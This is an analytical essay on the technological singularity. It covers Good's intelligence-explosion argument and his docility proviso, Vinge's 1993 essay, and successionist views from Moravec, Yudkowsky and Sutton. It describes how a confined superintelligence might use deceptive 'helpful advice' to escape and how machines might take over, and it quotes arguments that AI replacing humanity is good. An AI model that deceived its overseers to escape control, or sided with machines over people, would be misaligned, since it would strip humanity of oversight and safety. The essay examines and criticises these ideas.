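# The technological singularity: a goal to reach or the end of human relevance

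## What the singularity is and three ways to read it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period when intelligence greater than human drives change beyond what people can follow or direct. Most writers expect that intelligence to come from AI, though some also include human minds enhanced by brain implants, computer networks or biology. Some writers look forward to the event, some dread it, and others claim only that nobody can predict what comes after it. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but a good part comes from people using one word for several ideas.

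### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance because it has no finite value there. A simple example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero.

If x is time, the singularity happens at a particular date. Suppose that some quantity, such as the speed of research, doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. However many of these intervals there are, they never add up to more than twenty years, so the quantity would pass every finite value within twenty years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and its simplest formula is 1/(T − t), where t is the present time and T is the date of the singularity. In hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises with the quantity, while in exponential growth it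 stays constant. A quantity that grows exponentially, doubling every ten years, has only quadrupled by year twenty and is still finite a million years later.

Growth can be extremely fast without leading to a mathematical singularity. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts the growth of "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) at about tenfold a year. Ten years of that would multiply it ten billion times, but the growth would still be exponential. The report notes that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, though people now use the word for the result of any very fast rise in AI. It adds that real systems usually meet frictions long before growth becomes infinite, so the curve flattens into an S shape. Nobody knows where the curve would flatten for AI.

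The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the word "singularity" to human history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that did much to spread the idea, Vinge (1993) quotes a 1958 recollection by one of von Neumann's colleagues that he saw technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, an essential singularity is one near which a function does not settle towards any value, not even infinity. It is unclear whether von Neumann meant the technical term, since the remark survives only second-hand.

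The other source of the metaphor is the physics of black holes, where people often confuse the event horizon with the singularity. A black hole is a region from which nothing, not even light, can escape, and the event horizon is its boundary. The singularity lies deeper in, where the structure of space and time breaks down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a person falling in would notice nothing unusual at the horizon. Her watch would run normally, and no instrument she carried could detect the crossing, because the horizon's position depends on the entire future of spacetime and not on anything near her. Observers at a safe distance would see her slow down and seem to freeze just above the horizon, and no signal from beyond it would ever reach them. Once inside, she could not avoid the singularity.

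The horizon therefore suggests a commitment that people might make without noticing, and also a limit on what they can see before they cross it. The singularity suggests that the rules themselves stop applying. Many physicists think that the singularities in Einstein's theory of gravity show a fault in the theory, which stops working at that point. A singularity in a forecast may likewise mean that the model has failed and the world carries on in some way that the model cannot describe. Human history does not follow Einstein's equations, and none of this is evidence about AI.

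### Superintelligence, self-improvement and explosion

Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. A program that beats everyone at the board game Go does not qualify, because it does only one thing. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition than most. They require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

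Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which then builds better AI, with little human help. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual tasks would also surpass them at designing machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and he counts both systems that improve their own files and systems that build an entirely new AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can also run through a research operation made up of AI agents, people and automated tests, as long as the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. That condition is demanding, and the fact that AI writes most of a company's code does not by itself show that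 the company has a self-sustaining loop.

An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine intelligence that such a loop is supposed to cause. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances fit into months or less. Whether this happens depends on two opposing effects. Better AI amounts to more and faster researchers, but discoveries also get harder to make as the easy ones run out. The balance between these effects is measured by r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1 once AI does all the research, the growing difficulty outweighs the gains from better AI and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1, which is the hyperbolic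 case.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. Possible obstacles include shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can last three months or more. The loop may also need more than better software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip technology and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The last would have the longest delays because it requires building factories. AI researchers disagree about whether any such explosion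 is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls recursive self-improvement the mechanism, the intelligence explosion the process, and the singularity the end state. These distinctions are useful, but they tie the singularity to recursive self-improvement. Slower change, with people involved at every step, might also take human affairs beyond what anyone can follow. The term "end state" also doesn't specify what that state would be like.

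### Goal, threshold, endpoint

One way to read the singularity is as a goal worth reaching. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, expects people to merge with their machines and be much better off for it.

The threshold reading treats the singularity as a limit beyond which existing models and predictions fail, whether the result is good or bad. Vinge called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

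On the endpoint reading, the singularity is the point when people stop mattering. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) describes one version of this reading, the fear that AI may "end the era of human control on planet Earth".

The three readings concern different questions, so a person can hold more than one, though people often argue as if they had to choose. The goal reading is about whether the event is good, the threshold reading about whether anyone can predict it, and the endpoint reading about what happens to people. Someone who thinks machines would make worthier heirs than our own descendants holds both the goal and endpoint readings. Vinge held all three. In the essay that gave the threshold reading its best-known sentence, he also wrote that "the human era will be ended", and near its close he allowed that, from one angle, the prospect fits "many of our happiest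 dreams".

The three readings conflict if they are stated strongly enough. If nothing can be known about life after the singularity, no one can justifiably say that it will be wonderful or that people will not matter in it. Vinge avoided this problem because he thought we could still learn a little about that life from analogies, such as the rise of humankind or the way people treat animals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related complaint in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He sorted talk of the singularity into three schools. The first holds that technology accelerates along smooth curves, so forecasters can date the singularity's arrival. The second, which he named the Event Horizon and credited to Vinge, holds that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind would do. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky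 thought the three support one another in their mild forms but tend to contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction that the second school rules out and assuming slower progress than the third expects. His schools concern how the change would come about, while the goal, threshold and endpoint readings concern what it would amount to, so the two sets don't match one to one, although the strong versions conflict in both.

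### What it means for people to matter

The endpoint reading is the hardest of the three to define, because people can matter in at least four ways. They have control if they decide what happens, and economic relevance if others need their work. They have intellectual relevance if they add to knowledge and can understand it, and moral relevance if their lives count and have purpose.

People often have one kind of relevance without another. No employer needs a retired woman living on her pension, but people still think her life matters, and her vote counts as much as her daughter's. A constitutional monarch is honoured and signs every law but does not decide what the laws contain. A patient can choose between two operations without understanding the science behind either, so she has control with little intellectual relevance. In the grimmest case, slavery, whole economies depended on the work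 of people whose owners allowed them no say in anything, and being needed did not protect them.

Even moral relevance has two parts, a life that matters and a sense of purpose, and a person can have the first without the second. The retired woman's life matters as much as ever, but she may still wonder what her days are for.

The monarch's position matters most for the arguments about AI, because losing control in that way can be comfortable and can even look like high status. The best outcome Vinge imagined for people who stayed as they were was to be treated well and given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", though they would make no decisions.

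Genewein and colleagues run into a similar split with another definition of superintelligence, which they label "human obsolescence". A system would meet it if it performed about as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They prefer their other definition, partly because people would still have to use such a system to produce results that people find worthwhile, which in their view leaves humans "far from obsolescence". This seems right, but people would then matter because they give the instructions or benefit from the results, and would no longer have any part in the thinking, which was the kind of relevance under threat.

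### One event under three readings

Suppose that in 2030 AI research becomes fully automated, and that people are by then living longer and richer lives. The date is invented, but companies are aiming for dates near it. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that the company was building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. At Anthropic, another leading AI company, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. That is still well short of full automation. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had yet achieved recursive self-improvement.

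Longer and richer lives seem to support reading the singularity as a goal, but they aren't enough to show that it was a success. The figures may be averages, so we would need to know who got the extra years and money. We would also need to know whether automation contributed, since ordinary medicine and economic growth also lengthen and enrich lives, and whether the gains would last. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. They also observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture each vaccine and give it to people one by one. Life could therefore be good in 2030 and terrible by 2032. Even if the gains lasted, whether long and comfortable lives were all that people wanted is a question of value that we can't settle with statistics.

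Calling the same event a break requires failed predictions, and automation does not guarantee any. If r turned out to be 1, AI could do all the research while progress continued at its old rate, and the old forecasts might still hold. The first step is therefore to check whether the pace changed. Even a large change would not be enough, because acceleration can be predictable, as it is for a falling stone. Better evidence would be forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, with a record of which ones missed and by how much. The example also fits poorly with the strongest version of the threshold reading. Optimists have long predicted longer and richer lives, so at least some of their expectations would have held beyond the threshold.

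The endpoint reading needs the most further support. Full automation of AI research would remove human work from one field, and people might still earn wages in all the others. Whether they had lost their economic relevance would depend on whether their new wealth came from wages or from dividends and state payments. Their intellectual relevance would depend on whether anyone could still follow the research or add to it. Moral relevance is harder to check. Good treatment would be some sign that those in charge, human or machine, thought people's lives mattered, but it would be little evidence of whether people found purpose in their lives.

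People might still seem to be in control in 2030 and gradually lose that control later. Chan and colleagues warn that as people take less part in AI research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and fix problems. A country of pensioners who can still vote out their government could have the same incomes and life expectancy as a country of powerless monarchs. The difference would show only if people tried to stop or redirect the research, which they would have little reason to do in a good year.

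## 1958 to 1993: the end of the human era

### A remark in a tribute

The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958), a fellow mathematician and friend of twenty-five years, recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

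This is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought. The sentence about the singularity has no quotation marks, so the wording may be Ulam's own. Just before that sentence, Ulam quotes another of von Neumann's remarks word for word, a worry that people might lose interest in abstract science. Ulam (1957) also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the draft in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes.

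The remark does not mention intelligent machines or whether the change would be good. Von Neumann worked on a theory of automata in his last years, which Ulam describes elsewhere in the tribute without connecting it to the singularity. The phrase "as we know them" also makes the claim fairly mild. Farming, for example, ended human affairs as hunters knew them, and people mattered just as much afterwards.

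Ulam compared von Neumann's way of forecasting events to analytic continuation, a method for extending a function beyond its original domain. Such an extension cannot cover a singularity, so by analogy von Neumann's method would fail at a singularity in history, though Ulam did not draw this connection himself. Ulam reported that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but that von Neumann also thought another calamity was extremely likely soon after the war, and none came.

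In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only more technical riches than people would ever properly absorb. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes a 2001 interview in which he agreed that von Neumann's idea and his own both lead to a situation people cannot know. In his version, he said, this is because technology has created something smarter than they are.

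That difference affects whether people still matter. Humans continue to invent ordinary technology even when it advances too fast for anyone to understand all of it, but they lose that role once something smarter does the inventing.

### Good's argument and its proviso

The fear that machines would take over is older than Ulam's tribute. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, saying in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control. I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed the argument into a few lines. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

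1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the improvements would not soon run out.
5. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
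6. Conclusion: if they build one and let it design others, an intelligence explosion will follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The fourth step is open to question, though Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His definition compares the machine only with people, and a machine could beat every human engineer and still have great difficulty improving its own design. The definition also compares it with one person at a time, while thousands of people work on a modern computer chip. A machine that outdid each of them separately might still be slower than all of them together. Genewein and colleagues' stricter definition avoids this second problem but makes the fifth premise harder to satisfy.

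Good defended the fifth premise with rough estimates of cost. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, and that our ancestors had been human for only about a million of them. He concluded that most of the difficulty lay in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce the intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. In 1965 he used similar reasoning against the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said it was pointless to build a machine as clever as a man when people could make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but replied that for twice the money it could probably be ultraintelligent.

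In 1962 he guessed that the machine would be built in 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it before the century ended. Both dates passed without one. His argument survives because none of its premises contains a date, but the missed dates are a reason to distrust his estimates of how soon the machine would arrive. He had also admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

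Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The word "need" implies that people could go on inventing, but nobody would depend on the results. In 1962 he had written that human scientists might have to take a secondary role. In a 1959 report, quoted in Stafforini's *Irving John Good*, he expected that people would no longer have to work. So even in Good's favourable outcome, people would lose their economic relevance and much of their intellectual relevance, though they might remain in control.

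Control depends on the condition that ends Good's sentence, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote Good often leave this out. The collection of Good's sayings at organism.earth ends the quotation at "ever make".

Good's proviso requires more than obedience, because he did not expect people to know how to control the machine, so it would have to teach them. Its advice would be honest if it were already docile, but otherwise might be a trick, which its owners would struggle to detect because the machine is better at the subject than they are. They might manage it if checking a method of control were much easier than inventing one, as checking a proof is often easier than finding it. But Good also thought that ultraintelligent machines would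 design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess, so docility would have to survive every redesign.

Without the proviso, the premises still lead to an explosion, but they are no reason to want one. Good's own estimate of the machine's value shows this. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain". The human race might gain a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might become redundant.

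The 1965 paper opens with the claim that man's survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1998 Good wrote a biographical note for an award. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat later found it among Good's papers. Good wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a takeover by the machines. He did not withdraw any premise of his argument, but he no longer expected people to keep control, and this alone was enough for him to see the machine as a threat to human survival rather than a goal.

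### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. By his own account, he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first published piece on the subject.

In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and thought it already troubled his fellow novelists. A writer setting a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

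Vinge's complaint that his job as a writer had become impossible fits the threshold reading, but that reading is less neutral about human relevance than it first appears. He explained in the 2001 interview that the future would be unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". On that account, prediction fails because people have already lost the leading role in events. He joined the two ideas again in a short summary that Elon University quotes, where smarter machines mean the end of the human era and "singularity" refers to what nobody can know afterwards. Other writers later disputed how unknowable such a future would be.

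### The 1993 essay

Vinge presented the longer version in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He gave four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that we could reasonably call the users superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. He saw the variety of routes as another reason to expect at least one to succeed.

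The first three routes depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computers. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range with four years left as of December 2026. He gave specific years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years.

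The uncertainty was larger than the window suggests. At a 1992 workshop Vinge described, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. The result would probably look like a golden age, but progress would end.

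His argument for rapid change was an analogy with evolution, so it did not depend on computer chips. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which tests each possibility on living creatures. People can imagine what would happen and reject a bad idea without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such simulations much faster than we can would have a similar advantage over us. The analogy makes a large jump in speed plausible, but it gives little reason to expect one on problems where the delay comes from waiting for an experiment to finish.

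Vinge then separated two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a mind like ours running much faster, while strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at enormous speed, which would not gain any human insight even from a thousand years of a dog's life.

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and using their results safely. Vinge argued that speed alone could let such a machine escape. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One minute for the jailers would last almost two years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to an escape. Vinge's doubts about predicting the world after the singularity depend on strong superhumanity, but his argument about control does not,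 so people could lose control to a mind they understood fairly well.

Vinge also argued that such machines would not remain tools, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He was answering Good, whose proviso he had just quoted in full. The comparison shows that a species does not control others simply because it existed first. But rabbits did not design people, and whoever builds a machine has some influence over what it wants. Parents are far more intelligent than their babies and still get up for them at night, because evolution made them care. In his 1959 report, Good had asked for something closer to this, machines with the aim of serving human beings. Vinge's analogy gives strong reason to doubt that people could keep control of a superior mind that wants something else. It is a weaker argument against building one that wants to help, although people would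 then be relying on its goodwill.

Vinge thought that if the worst happened, extinction might not be the scariest possibility. Superhuman minds could still use human-level ones as components, some only for signal processing. Others might be very humanlike, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital. These might be the closest thing left to humanity. He had little to offer against this except a rule he attributed to Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. He admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

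### Becoming our own successors

Two of Vinge's four routes start with human minds, and a third includes them. He used the term "intelligence amplification" for the approach through networks and closer links between people and computers. He thought it would probably be easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind and engineers could add to it without first working out what it is. He also thought a scientist with a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested building portable interfaces, treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool, and letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, which players later tried.

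Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer because people would take part in it, but he concluded that it might only give them more options. It could create a sinister elite, and millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) was more favourable to amplification. He suggested that researchers with enhanced minds might keep up with events for longer, and that spreading the benefits widely would draw on the wisdom of many people.

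In the essay's last section, Vinge described the best outcome people could ask for. If they could shape the singularity exactly as they liked, he thought they would choose to become their own successors. Any injustice would be milder because the new beings would remember where they came from. Those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and lives could last as long as the universe.

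Vinge found a problem even with this, the most favorable view of the singularity as a goal. He argued that a mind that never grows cannot live forever in any interesting sense, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". If the mind does keep growing, it eventually becomes so great that it may have little fellow-feeling for the person it once was. It would still contain everything in the original, but only as a tiny part.

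Both halves of the dilemma are open to doubt. A person who forgets past pleasures might find them fresh again, even if an observer could see the repetition. Most adults have very little in common with themselves at age four, but we don't usually think the four-year-old died. If each stage of a person's life grows out of the one before, and she wants to move on to the next, it seems reasonable to say that she has survived. That becomes harder to say if she would come to regard her earlier self much as we regard an insect.

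Vinge's other worry is harder to answer with examples from ordinary life. He expected superhuman minds to exchange far more information than speech can carry, and perhaps to copy and merge parts of themselves. A self might grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on, whereas children who grow up remain separate people. When people ask whether they would still matter, they usually assume that there will be a definite number of separate people. That assumption fails even in Vinge's best case, where nobody is harmed. He thought this was a deeper problem than humanity losing its central place, because it contradicts "our most deeply held notions of being".

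Vinge asked whether the dream or the nightmare was the valid view. He answered that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated minds that do not change. He settled on the threshold reading and applied it to values as well as forecasts. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version of the essay, keeps this answer but has no abstract, and so lacks the announcement that the human era will end.

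He did not hold the position in its strongest form, since he made some fairly hopeful claims about what lies past the threshold. He thought that some notions of ethics would still apply, and that much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

### Whether competition makes it unavoidable

Vinge claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding an advance, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else" will get it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He offered no historical cases, and the only ban he mentioned came from fiction.

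The claim fits badly with his view that such a machine would be nobody's tool. If two rival states both accept that view, each expects to lose control whichever of them builds the machine, so neither gains by going first and each would prefer that nobody build it. A state has reason to race to the last step only if it expects to control its own machine or fears its rival's machine more than its own.

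Vinge's argument is stronger for the steps before the last one. A slightly better program earns money or wins battles now, and nobody may know which improvement will be decisive. He expected the event to surprise even the researchers involved, who would think they were only adjusting parameters. Competitors could then reach, one profitable step at a time, a result that all of them would have refused at the start. To prevent this, they would need a way to recognise a dangerous step beforehand and an agreement not to take it.

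They would also need to be able to check whether the others had stopped. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from far away. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it but ran a large secret programme. Work on superhuman AI would be easier to detect, like the nuclear tests, if it required huge computing centres, and harder, like the biological weapons, if a small group could do it on ordinary machines. The number of rivals also matters. France and China stayed out of the 1963 agreement and continued testing in the atmosphere, though a rival that stayed out of an AI treaty would threaten it only if that rival could build superhuman AI.

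Vinge did not distinguish rivalry between firms from rivalry between states, but firms are easier to restrain. A government can fine a company or close it, and a rule that binds all competitors puts none of them at a disadvantage. Restraining foreign firms, however, requires agreements between states. Good had once been hopeful about such agreements. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and he imagined that an American and a Russian machine might meet at a summit and decide to connect themselves. By 1998 he had lost that hope and thought of people as lemmings.

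Vinge also assumed that any rules strict enough to restrain a machine would make it less able, so competition would favour the dangerous models. This is surely true of some rules. But a general has little use for a weapon that ignores orders, and a company that loses control of its product may lose its customers. Competition can therefore reward developers for preventing faults that buyers can see, but not faults that stay hidden until the machine is powerful enough for them to matter.

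Vinge had a strong case against a ban in one country or a treaty that nobody could check. He did not show that a checkable agreement among a few capable states would fail, or that delay would be worthless. In the essay, he wrote that people could still set the starting conditions, as a small push can decide how an avalanche begins. By 2005 he was calling the singularity "not at all a sure thing" and hoping for a transition that took years. He feared one that might take less than a hundred hours, perhaps at the climax of an arms race. He still thought banning research was futile, but he recommended ways to influence the pace and let more people take part.

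## 1988 onwards: machine successors as the goal

Vinge declined to call the end of the human era either good or evil, but other writers have called it good. They combine the goal and endpoint readings by arguing that the singularity is worth reaching because machines will take over from people. This is now usually called successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

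### Moravec's artificial children

In *Mind Children*, published five years before Vinge's essay, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) gave the view its best-known image. He foresaw a world in which the human race's "own artificial progeny" had usurped it, and he insisted that this was "not oblivion".

Moravec began from the fact that people inherit both genes and a culture, which includes everything stored in libraries and computers. Culture still needs human bodies to maintain it, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of them to the next, and human DNA will "find itself out of a job". Moravec did not think much would be lost. When a person dies, their genes usually survive in children and other relatives, but much of what they learned disappears.

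This explains how a culture could continue without people. It is less clear whether people would still care about that culture, since machines that no longer needed people might keep scientific knowledge such as physics but not traditions such as lullabies.

Moravec gave the rest of his forecast in a 1995 interview, Platt's *Superhumanism*. He predicted that by about 2040 robots would do every job better than people, who would live comfortably on a tax on automated companies. Then a company with a research division in space would go out of business and leave its machines unsupervised. They would compete, evolve and eventually want the Earth. Moravec did not expect humanity to last long after that, but he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless", and that the machines might later re-create people in simulations out of historical interest. He would not call it a demise. He said the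 robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

His predicted dates moved later over time. In the preface to his next book, Moravec (1998) recalled arguing in 1978 that a crash programme might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years. In 1988 he expected it in forty years, on computers costing ten thousand dollars. In 1998 he again expected it in forty years, but on computers costing a tenth as much.

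### Yudkowsky's allegiance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, held a harsher version of the view as a teenager. In a 1998 symposium comment on Vinge, he warned readers that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity".

He thought every intelligent species would reach the singularity unless it destroyed itself first. The first minds beyond the human level would speed up technology and unsettle society, perhaps for a generation. Then an AI able to rewrite itself would become far more intelligent, possibly in a fraction of a second. He expected this to end human civilisation, although people might survive. He did not know whether the new minds would upgrade people or take them apart for spare atoms, and wrote that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". His T-shirts bore the words "Singularity 2005", which he described as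 a target date and not a prediction. His own guess was the same as Vinge's.

He sided with the machines because he could not work out what was ultimately good and believed they could. Superintelligent beings, he thought, would be better at discovering the good, more likely to be motivated by it and better able to bring it about. They would also think of any sound objection to their actions, and would stop. If they exterminated someone, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim, given the same intelligence, would agree to die.

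The whole argument depends on the premise that moral truth is objective and that intelligent beings find and follow it. Yudkowsky acknowledged the first part, writing that he was assuming "questions of morality are questions of truth" and that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality was instead arbitrary and a product of evolution.

The last part of the premise, that whoever finds the truth will follow it, is at least as doubtful. A successful fraudster understands honesty very well, because he needs to know what honest people will believe. Someone could therefore accept that there are moral facts and that a superintelligence would know all of them, and still have no idea how it would behave.

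He also based his advice to engineers on this premise. He thought it a "hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals, because the words in a command such as "serve humans" could come to mean something else. He preferred an AI that held its goals only because logic supported them. If its reasoning went wrong, he expected the goals to collapse and the machine to do nothing. But if no goal follows from logic alone, such a design can at best produce a machine that never does anything, and its builders would be under pressure to add a goal.

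### What replaced the premise

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring the singularity closer. Within eight months he began to worry that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long design document, he treated benevolence as something engineers had to build in. He still distrusted fixed commands, so he wanted the AI to regard its goals as an imperfect copy of what its programmers had meant, and to accept their corrections.

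By 2009 he thought that even a nearly perfect copy of human values might be worthless. His essay "Value Is Fragile" imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Each moment would be as good as the last, but the future would lack nearly everything that makes one worth having.

The premise was replaced by the idea that a system can be highly intelligent and pursue almost any goal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at working out which actions lead to which results, and a system can apply that skill to whatever result it is after. Bostrom had already made the point in the 1998 symposium, where he imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches.

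Some philosophers would disagree. Kant held that reason by itself gives us a motive to act morally, and some still defend that view. If they are right, a sufficiently rational machine might be morally good. It seems unwise to risk the species on this view, though, because philosophers have disputed it for more than two centuries and we would learn whether it is true only after building the machine.

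The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not show that a real AI would want anything harmful. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, adds that developers train AI systems without designing what goes on inside them, and that training for one kind of behaviour can leave a system with preferences nobody chose. Similarly, evolution selected people for eating well, and they invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with strange preferences would use up what people need to live, without malice towards them. Yudkowsky had considered something like this in 1998, when he wrote of spare atoms, and since then his opinion of what would be left afterwards has changed more than his forecast.

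### Successionism today

Richard Sutton is the most eminent person now arguing for succession. He is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that no single authority or agreed view governs humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people augmented by AI.

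The fourth step is doubtful as a general law, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. Vinge's comparison with chimpanzees supports it better, because the difference in intelligence is far greater. The argument's larger gap is that showing succession is inevitable does not show that it is good. People can regret what they cannot prevent and try to influence the form it takes. Sutton himself told Patel that some versions of succession would be worse than others.

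Sutton had a separate reason for welcoming machine successors. He described plants, animals and people as replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. AI, in his view, belongs to an age of design, in which minds understand how they are made and can improve the plan. He ranked this change with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe. His talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him calling the outcome an "unalloyed good". However, his contrast between replication and design fits today's AI badly. Developers train a large network and then study it to find out how it works, which is closer to Sutton's description of having children than of design.

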